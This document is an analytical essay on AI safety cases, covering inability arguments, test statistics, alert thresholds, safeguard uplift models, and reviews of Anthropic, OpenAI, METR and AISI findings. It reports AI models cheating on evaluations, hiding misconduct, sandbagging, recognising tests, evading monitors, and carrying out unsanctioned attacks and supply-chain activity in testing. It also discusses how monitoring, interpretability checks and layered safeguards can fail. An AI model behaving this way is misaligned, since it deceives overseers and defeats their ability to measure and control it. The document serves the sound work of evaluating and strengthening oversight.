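Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They divide attacks into known and novel kinds, because a developer can list the known kinds and test for them. Each entry on the list combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the system cannot make this person as capable as a "cybersecurity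 apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker.

They advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, which need the least sophisticated skills. If the system cannot help even with these, they argue, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. This saves a lot of testing, but it assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for AI, which is only roughly true. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of an Anthropic model from July 2026, writes that the model looked marginally better at virology than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic nevertheless considered it weaker, because it misjudged the scope of tasks and kept checking its own work needlessly. So its trouble with planning did not show that it would fail a specialist's question.

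Nobody can write tests for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. They admit that harm might spread faster than the developer notices it, and that a developer has strong incentives not to shut down its own product. This part of the template is really a safeguard argument, and it is of little use to a developer that publishes its model's weights.

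For the known attacks, the developer needs proxy tasks, which are tests it can safely run in place of the dangerous activity. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. These are easy to grade, because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. One set of challenges covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. An attacker has to do both, so a low score on either set is enough for the argument. That inference fails if the attacker can get the missing half elsewhere, for instance by buying it from a criminal.

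A score means nothing until the developer knows how people do on the same tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that technical people without security training solve 10 percent of the challenges using only a search engine, and that apprentices solve 40 percent. If the untrained people reach 22 percent with the model's help, the model has helped them but has not turned them into apprentices, so the claim in the template survives. The company in the running example would be in trouble with the same result, because its claim allows no more than a doubling. (This assumes that test scores track the chance of a successful attack, which the company would also have to argue.)

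Baselines like these are hard to get. Volunteers in a study lack a real attacker's motives and face different practical constraints, and asking experts to estimate the scores replaces a measurement with an opinion. Goemans and colleagues also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, so they suggest having outsiders check the selection. Another suggestion is to test whether someone can predict, from the results so far, how the model will do under untested conditions.

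To run the tests, the developer can give people the model and measure how much better they do on the tasks. This is expensive, but it gives the most direct evidence of how much the model would help an attacker. Or it can have the model attempt the tasks alone or with hints from an evaluator. These automated tests cover an attacker who builds an agent around the model and gets more out of it than he would by chatting. In either kind of test, the developer has to show that its elicitation was good enough. It should also set its thresholds conservatively, so that a moderate improvement in the model's capabilities after release does not make the claim false.

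Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in the template as either true or false, but acknowledge that real developers would be surer of some claims than others. This matters because small doubts about individual claims add up. If an argument depends on six claims and the developer is 95 percent sure of each, it should be only 74 percent sure that all six are true, assuming the errors are independent.

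### When the attacker is the model itself

In a 2025 safety case, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same reasoning to a threat that does not involve misuse. They argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. Nobody knows how to show reliably that a model has no hidden aims, so they argue instead that the model would not be able to act on such aims.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety case's argument as having two branches. The first is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the setting it is running in. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, which Google DeepMind concluded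 after testing both with proxy tasks.

The stealth requirement is based on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company they work for, so a model under comparable oversight would need to be about as skilled as those few. Awareness is required because a model that does not know that anyone is watching it, or what it has access to, would struggle to plan around either. Broadly, the stealth tasks test whether the model can get round oversight unnoticed, and the awareness tasks test whether it can use knowledge of its own situation to remove limits placed on it. Google DeepMind released the tests publicly, so other people can run them on newer models.

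Harm is said to require both abilities, so the argument can still hold if Google DeepMind is wrong about one of them. Suppose it had a 10 percent chance of being wrong about each of stealth and awareness. If the mistakes were independent, it would be wrong about both only 1 percent of the time. But a model that deliberately failed tests would fail both sets. If half of each 10 percent came from that one cause, the chance of being wrong about both would be a little over 5 percent, and the second set of tests would add much less protection than if the mistakes were independent.

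The argument also depends on whether severe harm requires both abilities, which Barrett and colleagues dispute, and on how well test results predict behavior in deployment. Even if severe harm does require both, the case will not last. Phuong and colleagues expected it to hold only for the near future. Developers want their models to understand their tools and situation because that makes them more useful, so ordinary product work will tend to make the awareness half of the argument false.

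### What a run of failures can show

Suppose the company in the running example gives its model 60 trials at a difficult proxy task and it fails every time. The model's true success rate could still be above zero, since a model that succeeds one time in a hundred would fail all 60 trials more than half the time. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 4.9 percent, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 4.9 percent. As a shortcut, the 95 percent upper bound after *n* trials with no successes is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

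| Trials, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% (10⁻⁷) |

A success rate just under 4.9 percent may still be unsafe. If an attacker can try fifty times and can tell when an attempt has worked, a rate of 4.9 percent per attempt gives him a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Even after 300 test attempts that all failed, the company could only say that his chance is below about 39 percent. How reassuring a run of failures is therefore depends on whether a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker.

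The trials are also rarely independent. Sixty trials may be twelve tasks with five attempts at each. If the model lacks the knowledge a task requires, it will fail all five attempts for the same reason, and the company will learn almost nothing from the last four. In the worst case, the company effectively has twelve trials, and the upper bound rises to 22 percent.

The last row of the table shows why testing can't establish that a risk is below 10⁻⁷, the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. The company would need something like 30 million different tasks. That is a bigger obstacle than computing power, because ten thousand copies of the model could finish 30 million ten-minute trials in three weeks. To turn the result into a yearly risk of deaths, the company would also have to estimate how well the tasks represent a real attack and rely on the earlier guesses about how many people would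 try one. Errors in these estimates would be far larger than 10⁻⁷.

A developer might try to get below the limit by multiplying the bounds for each stage of an attack. If an attack had four stages and the model had failed all 60 trials at each, the product of the four upper bounds on its success rate would be about six in a million, still more than fifty times the limit. The multiplication is also invalid, because a model that turned out to be better than expected at one stage would probably be better at the others too, and a human attacker could do some of the stages himself.

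Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk because they thought that connecting test scores to a numerical risk threshold would suggest more rigour than anyone could achieve. They conceded that a qualitative limit leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

A claim about capability is easier to support statistically. If a novice with the model solves 12 out of 60 challenges, the company can be 95 percent confident that the novice's true success rate is below about 30 percent. If apprentices solve 40 percent of the challenges, 60 trials are therefore enough to show that the novice performs worse than they do, provided that the trials are close to independent.

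### Alert thresholds

A developer that tests its models only periodically also has to account for capability gains between tests. Google DeepMind does this by setting an alert threshold below each capability threshold. Barrett and colleagues report that, according to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, the company sets the alert threshold low enough that if a model stays below it, models developed before the next regular round of testing can be assumed to stay below the capability threshold too.

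Suppose the capability threshold corresponds to the apprentices' 40 percent, and a company's models have never gained more than 12 points between rounds of testing. The company therefore sets its alert 12 points below the threshold, at 28 percent. A new model that scores 31 percent has passed the alert without reaching the capability threshold. The company now has to look more closely, perhaps with harder tasks, better elicitation or a study with human participants. It may well conclude that the model is still below the threshold. But a 12-point gain would bring the next model to 43 percent, so the company should also test sooner than planned and start building the safeguards it would need.

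The 12 points are based on past progress, and progress can speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 report in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If the company in this example sped up by as much, its models could gain about 23 points between rounds. A model at 27 percent would trigger no alert, and its successor could be at 50 percent before anybody tested again. The company would have to lower the alert to 17 percent or test almost twice as often. But if the alert is so low that every model triggers it, the closer assessment can become a formality.

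### Anthropic's findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains two findings that the model is below a threshold. One is that it falls below CB-2, Anthropic's level for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, the level for known weapons, and relies on safeguards there. Across the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged to rule out CB-2 for that model. These weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

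Arguing from particular weaknesses is useful because readers can tell that the argument would no longer hold for a model without them. Arguing by comparison with an earlier model is more fragile. In June, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the threshold for automated AI research because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. That argument is strong if the judgement about Mythos 5 was right. In July, Anthropic described the research abilities of Claude Opus 5 as comparable to those of Mythos 5, and by September it rated Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Mythos 5.1. Once a new model matches the earlier one, the comparison alone cannot show that the new model is below the threshold. Any mistake about the Mythos models also carries over to every model that Anthropic compares with them.

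Anthropic's other finding about Opus 5.5 concerns this research threshold. The company says the model is far from substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. It also says external testing produced consistent findings. METR did some of that testing, with ten business days of access and five tasks. METR (2026) states in its summary that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

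METR's November report is a better check, though it covers all of Anthropic and not only Opus 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but after allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but this share is also very uncertain.

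Those numbers leave it unclear whether AI has doubled the pace. Eighty percent of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6. METR also warns that its index might exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that they worked up to 12 times faster with the latest model, because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

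People who compare the evidence with Anthropic's policy have been less hesitant. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced, based on what it expects from future models, that it had reached the threshold.

The September finding could still have been correct when Anthropic made it. METR's estimate includes unreleased models, some of which finished training in September or October. Infobae notes that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which excluded those models, gave 1.7. But a doubling must be "sustained" to count, which delays reporting. If it has to last six months, a company whose research doubled in speed in July cannot report it until January. A system card about one released model also leaves out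 stronger models that the company's researchers may already be using.

Outsiders cannot easily resolve this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy.

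### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR did not trust the test scores. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

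| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

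OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further than METR and also places Sol below the lower High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI treats Sol as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and bases its argument there on safeguards.

METR's conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends on fairly smooth progress, and sudden jumps in ability are among the things tests are supposed to detect. It also matters how cheating is scored. Counting it as failure makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do, but in an inability argument it favours the developer. A model that can find and extract a hidden answer has shown some skill, and for threats such as hacking or escaping control that may be the relevant skill. A cautious writer would fix the scoring rule before testing and check whether the claim still holds when cheating counts as success.

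### When a low score does not mean inability

Underestimating a model's ability is a more serious danger for an inability argument than overestimating it because the model cheated. The simplest cause of underestimation is weak elicitation. Testers may use poor prompts, leave out tools that an attacker would have, or give up too early.

Goemans and colleagues would match the elicitation effort to the attacker's skill. Limited elicitation may be enough for a claim about novices, but a claim about sophisticated attackers requires the best available methods, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work in many steps, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Testers should ideally continue until no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. They should then give an independent reviewer their report and the transcripts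 of individual runs. They can also watch public leaderboards to see whether anyone is getting better results from similar models.

None of this rules out an attacker with better resources. A state may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to fine-tune on, and people who find a better method may keep it to themselves. The developer's remaining option is to leave a wide margin below the threshold, but it has to guess how wide the margin should be because it has not seen these methods.

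Sandbagging is harder to address because the model itself causes the low score. Goemans and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for this problem too. If testers train the model on successful solutions, a model that has been holding back should start to do well. It could resist the training only if its abilities had made a sudden and significant jump, which developers can watch for by tracking how performance changes as models grow. Fine-tuning can fail if the examples are poorly suited to the model, or if what it learns from them does not carry over to new tasks.

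In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that existing models could sandbag, but there is less reason for that confidence now. METR reports that Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior, and that incidents at OpenAI included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. This is not evidence that Sol deliberately failed a capability test, but developers can't assume that a model that hides its misconduct isn't sandbagging. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught such behavior, since that suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less often, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

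A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This awareness undermines a capability test only if the model also has a reason to do badly, such as expecting that a high score will lead its developer to restrict it.

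Developers can make their tests look more like ordinary work, read the model's reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, and compare its test results with its behavior in everyday use inside the company. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, a practice that would give the model a reason to conceal its intentions there. METR also says that ordinary testing before release cannot confirm that models are not just getting better at evading the monitoring. Confirming that would take deep access to the company's internal systems. Events outside the planned tests can also change a developer's risk assessment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

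### When the model passes the tests

The problems above all concern tests that the model fails. Models increasingly pass, and a passed test cannot support a claim of inability. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated" (models score at or near the maximum) and that the company now decides by general impression. He had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was breaking down, although he agreed with releasing that model.

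A model can score high on a test without having reached the threshold. The company in the running example might find that its model answers every question about laboratory methods but still cannot guide a novice through an experiment. The company could then replace the question test with a study in which novices do harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Such a study, like Anthropic's measures of its own research pace, is closer to what the threshold describes than a question test is, but it takes longer to run and leaves more room for judgement.

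Developers could also respond with harder tests, but these quickly require a lot of human work. To calibrate a test around the 270-hour figure for Sol, a developer would need people to complete tasks that take nearly seven working weeks each. Having three people separately complete each of twenty such tasks would take 16,200 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The developer would probably have a newer model to test before the results were ready.

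A developer that cannot afford such a test, or whose model succeeds at it, can release a less capable model or restrict who gets access. Otherwise it has to treat the model as having reached the threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, and argue that its safeguards are good enough.

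## Arguing that the safeguards suffice once a threshold is reached

Suppose the company in the running example finds in its laboratory study that novices with the unguarded model are ten times as likely to succeed as those without it. Its claim allowed no more than a doubling, so the inability argument has failed. The argument can also fail when the result is less clear. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it stepped up safeguard testing before it knew whether the model had reached that level.

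Once a system reaches a threshold, the developer concedes that it has the capability and makes a safeguard argument. The developer must show that the residual risk, the risk that remains after its protections, is acceptable.

The company therefore rewrites its claim:

> Version 2.1 of the model will at most double the average chance that a would-be attacker makes and releases a biological agent that kills at least 1,000 people, compared with using the internet and the best AI models of 2023. This claim covers free accounts for twelve months from release, with the model's refusals, monitoring and account checks in place.

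The attackers are still individuals or teams of up to five with no more than an undergraduate science degree. The claim now includes the word "average" because some people will get past the safeguards, and the model will multiply their chance of success by ten, so the claim can only hold across everyone who would try. The company also has to show that nobody will steal the weights and that its own staff will keep the safeguards running, neither of which mattered to the inability argument.

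### Measuring the effort that misuse takes

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such a case for an imaginary AI assistant. The top-level claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, keeps the expected amount of large-scale harm below a threshold *T*. The developer first has to turn its framework's verbal risk levels into numbers. It then tries to show that a model with dangerous capabilities and safeguards is about as risky as a less capable model without safeguards.

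The case covers people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to check requests and answers, checks users' identities, and bans accounts. It also pays people who report weaknesses, which it fixes by updating the model and classifiers every day.

To measure how well the safeguards work, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. Paid testers try to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long it takes. The developer also grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each tester relating time spent to requests fulfilled.

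The time an attacker needs is more informative than a refusal rate, because a model that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests may still answer one in twenty, and each failed attempt may take the attacker a minute or lose him his account. Clymer and colleagues measure the time lost to bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. Testers keep accounts that would have been banned, and the developer adds the time they would have lost to their total.

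The testers need to be better at getting past the safeguards than the attackers, or the developer will overestimate its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire people with a record of such work, give them at least a novice's resources, pay them well for success, and ensure they own no shares in the company. Apart from its routine fixes, the developer should not train its safeguards on the testers' attempts, because the safeguards might then work only against these testers.

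### From effort to expected attacks

Clymer and colleagues convert the measured effort into risk with what they call an uplift model. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, *a*, the damage from a successful attempt, *D*, and how long attackers are willing to keep trying, as a distribution *f*(*t*). They also estimate *p*(*t*), the probability that an attacker who spends time *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is then

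*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm that the release adds.

Safeguards enter the formula as a delay. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, *r* requests take him *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards they take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, where *E*(*r*) is the extra time that the testers' curves predict. Suppose 300 requests would give him a 1 percent chance of success. At ten requests a day, he would need 30 days without safeguards, or 90 days if the safeguards add 60. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, the safeguards stop four out of five of those who would otherwise have made all 300 requests.

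A simpler version treats safeguards as either deterring a person from using the model or failing to. In an illustrative case, 100 people attempt an attack each year. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without the model and a 1 percent chance with the unguarded model. People whom the safeguards deter still attempt the attack, but without the model. If the safeguards deter 90 of the 100, the expected number of successes is 90 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.01, or 0.19 a year.

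| Situation | Expected successes per year | Added by the model | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.10 | none | 10% |
| Guarded, 90 deterred | 0.19 | 0.09 | 17% |
| Guarded, 50 deterred | 0.55 | 0.45 | 42% |
| Unguarded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 63% |

If the safeguards deter 90 of the 100 attackers, the average attacker's chance is 1.9 times what it would be without the model, so the company's claim is barely true. If they deter only 50, it is 5.5 times as high. The safeguards still prevent almost half of the expected attacks, but the model adds five times as much risk as it does with 90 deterred. To show that the model at most doubles the average attacker's chance, the company has to show that its safeguards deter at least 89 of the 100.

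The result also depends on which people the safeguards deter. The ten who persist are probably more determined than the rest, and may be more able. Suppose each of them is three times as likely to succeed as the average attacker, with or without the model, and the other 90 are less likely to succeed, so that the totals for no model and for the unguarded model stay at 0.1 and 1.0. With the same 90 deterred, the expected number of successes is then 0.37 instead of 0.19, and the company's claim is false. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues allows for differences in how long attackers persist, but not for differences in skill.

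Nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, every number of successes in the table would be ten times as large, but the company's claim would be unaffected because it compares average chances of success. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also leaves out any harm from the model attracting more attackers. If publicity about the model inspired another hundred people to attempt an attack, the expected number of successes would double to 0.38, while the average attacker's chance would stay at 1.9 times the baseline. A claim about total harm, like that of Clymer and colleagues, should count the additional attackers, but their model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year.

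Clymer and colleagues write that some of the model's assumptions are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative, and they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Their outline of the finished case cites "expert assessment" as the evidence that the requests are representative, that the assumptions are conservative and that the estimates are cautious. The testers' hours are measured, but the conclusion also depends on numbers that the experts have to guess. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows a reviewer which guess the conclusion is most sensitive to.

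### Keeping the estimate current after release

Once an AI system is public, far more people look for weaknesses in its safeguards than any developer could hire. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue throughout deployment, with testers allowed to spend months on it. Each new result goes into the uplift model. If that model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

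The one-month response time is arbitrary, but a simulation can be used to check such a figure. In the simulation, the safeguards fail completely at some point after release. With the example settings, the risk then takes three months to exceed the threshold, because attackers need time to carry out their plans. A developer that responds within a month would be quick enough.

For a faster threat, a month would be too long. Suppose in the table's example that the safeguards deter 90 people for eleven months of the year and nobody in the remaining month, and that attackers can take advantage at once. The expected number of successes for the year rises from 0.19 to about 0.26, so the company's claim would no longer hold. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also think their method is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, or where there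 are too many routes to harm for any set of test requests to represent. Cyberattacks can have both features, which makes them a harder subject for this sort of safety case than biological weapons.

### From ASL-3 to OpenAI's Critical rating

By May 2025, Anthropic was relying on safeguards for a released model. In February, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had written that there was a substantial probability its next model would require the protections it called ASL-3, and it activated them for Claude Opus 4. Clymer and colleagues wrote their example safety case partly in response. They argued that some releases might soon be safe only because of safeguards, but that nobody had a systematic way to estimate risk from the results of attacks on safeguards.

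OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, but no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and had a working attack after 29 hours. That version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

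The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges against real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* calls "Elite". Another developer might have used that result to argue its model was below the threshold. Because OpenAI accepted the Critical rating, its case for release didn't depend on whether Astra had reached the threshold.

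OpenAI's published summary of its internal Safeguards Report covers two ways Astra could cause a disaster. A malicious person could use it for an attack, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody had authorised. To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. It refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology and passes them to a slower model that can block an answer. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky and bans some of them.

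Four private organisations attacked these safeguards with more visibility than an ordinary user has, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and added protections against them. It thinks universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests, probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

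Clymer and colleagues would measure how long an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, but OpenAI's summary does not include this figure. The closest it gives is a measure of OpenAI's own effort, some 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for one part of the automated testing. The summary also contains no estimate of the number of attackers or successful attacks. OpenAI's leadership had a fuller report when it concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release under its framework, but an outsider cannot tell how much risk it accepted.

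OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber features. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get them at first, and vetted defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In the system card's tests of writing a demonstration attack for a known kind of flaw, Astra completed 2.4 percent of the tasks with its standard safeguards and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI has therefore removed most of the protection that refusals provide for vetted users, so the argument that the safeguards suffice depends on OpenAI having chosen the right people and on nobody else getting into their accounts. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires extra account security from individual members.

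### What AISI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI's argument that its safeguards against unauthorised actions suffice begins with the model's training. In one test, it gave models very hard security exercises and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reported in September that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's system card describes independent evaluations of this kind, in which Astra attempted simulated attacks on open-source software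 maintainers and created fake identities. OpenAI left these findings out of its launch announcement.

Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI designed its test after the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. A model that has learned to avoid one kind of misconduct may still commit another. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's finding comes from simulations, so it does not show how often the released product would behave this way. The finding does mean that OpenAI cannot base its case on Astra's good behavior and has to rely more on the monitoring.

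OpenAI lists several gaps in that monitoring. The system runs alongside the model's work, so a harmful action can happen before the system intervenes. For some API requests, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the internal monitors while committing certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes succeeded.

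### When the model itself is the threat

A model can do harm without any malicious user. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The attacker calculation helps little with such a threat because it averages over many people who decide separately whether to try, most of whom give up. Copies of one model share the same training and much the same tendencies, so if one would sabotage its developer in a given situation, the others probably would too.

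Safeguard evaluations are also less trustworthy when the concern is that the model has aims of its own, because they assume that the model behaves in the test as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that even if a model had hidden aims, helping a novice make a weapon would be unlikely to serve them. That is plausible for misuse, but it doesn't address the risk that the model will act on its own aims in other ways.

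In 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of how a developer might argue in this situation for a model at ASL-4, a level above ASL-3 that Anthropic had not yet defined. The imaginary developer cannot rule out that its model could sabotage the organisation using it, hide its abilities or motives during testing, or undermine the systems that oversee it. Anthropic calls the problem recursive because the model could also sabotage the evaluations normally used to determine whether it can do these things.

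The first sketch relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers identify internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as deception or intent to carry out a harmful plan. If one of the most worrying patterns becomes active while the model is in use, the developer ends the session and investigates. To test this, one team deliberately trains misaligned models and another tries to catch them. The developer also never trains the model against these patterns, so that training doesn't teach it to suppress them.

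Anthropic identifies several problems with this approach. A pattern associated with harmful intent may also become active when the model writes a villain in a story. Researchers may miss the pattern that matters, and real misalignment may not resemble the kind they trained into their test models. It is also unclear what should count as passing. If the team trying to detect misaligned models misses one, improves its method and then catches the next ten, it may only have learned to recognise models made by the other team.

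Another sketch assumes that the model may be malign and argues that containment and monitoring would keep it from doing serious harm.

In the third approach, the developer asks whether training gave the model a reason to deceive. The developer gives the model a private space for reasoning that does not affect its reward, arranges for it to deceive between 10 and 90 percent of the time at first, and then continues training. If deceptive answers earn less reward than honest ones and become rarer, this training does not encourage deception. Anthropic intends this narrow argument for a model that monitors or grades other models. The developer must separately show that the model was not deceptive before this stage of training, and the written reasoning may not reflect what the model is really doing.

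Anthropic concluded that none of the sketches fully succeeds. It has since written reports on the risk of sabotage by its actual models, but the AISI findings suggest that the problem is no easier in practice. A developer can count the hours a tester needs to get past a classifier, but it has no comparable measure of how close a model is to sabotage. A model that never misbehaves in tests could be safe or have recognised the tests. In a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 8.8 percent of tasks, compared with 2.6 percent for Sol.

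### Layers that fail together

Developers usually answer doubts about any one safeguard by pointing to the others. Suppose three layers each stop 90 percent of harmful requests. If they fail independently, 0.1 percent of harmful requests get through all three. But a request that gets past the first layer is often unusual in a way that makes it more likely to get past the others. If it has an even chance of passing each of the other two, 2.5 percent get through, 25 times as many.

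If a developer builds its safeguard layers from the same examples of harm, they may all miss a kind of request that its experts overlooked. OpenAI tries to avoid this in biology by training Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. That should help, but the layers could still fail together, since the same company wrote the policy they all enforce.

The protections against misaligned behavior are linked in a more worrying way, because a model whose training had failed would have a motive to mislead the monitor. OpenAI's monitor checks Astra's actions and its written reasoning, which Astra produces itself. In tests with reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and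 monitors given a model's actions do better than those given only its reasoning. Even so, a reviewer should not multiply the failure rates of training and monitoring as if they were independent.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests show which component is weak, and combined tests can reveal problems in how components interact, even when each works correctly alone. The method of Clymer and colleagues doesn't fully meet this standard, because it tests bans separately from the other safeguards and then adds the results. AISI tests what models can do with some safety filters disabled. Its results are weak evidence about the full set of safeguards, so a reviewer would also want tests with every safeguard switched on.

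### When the safeguards change

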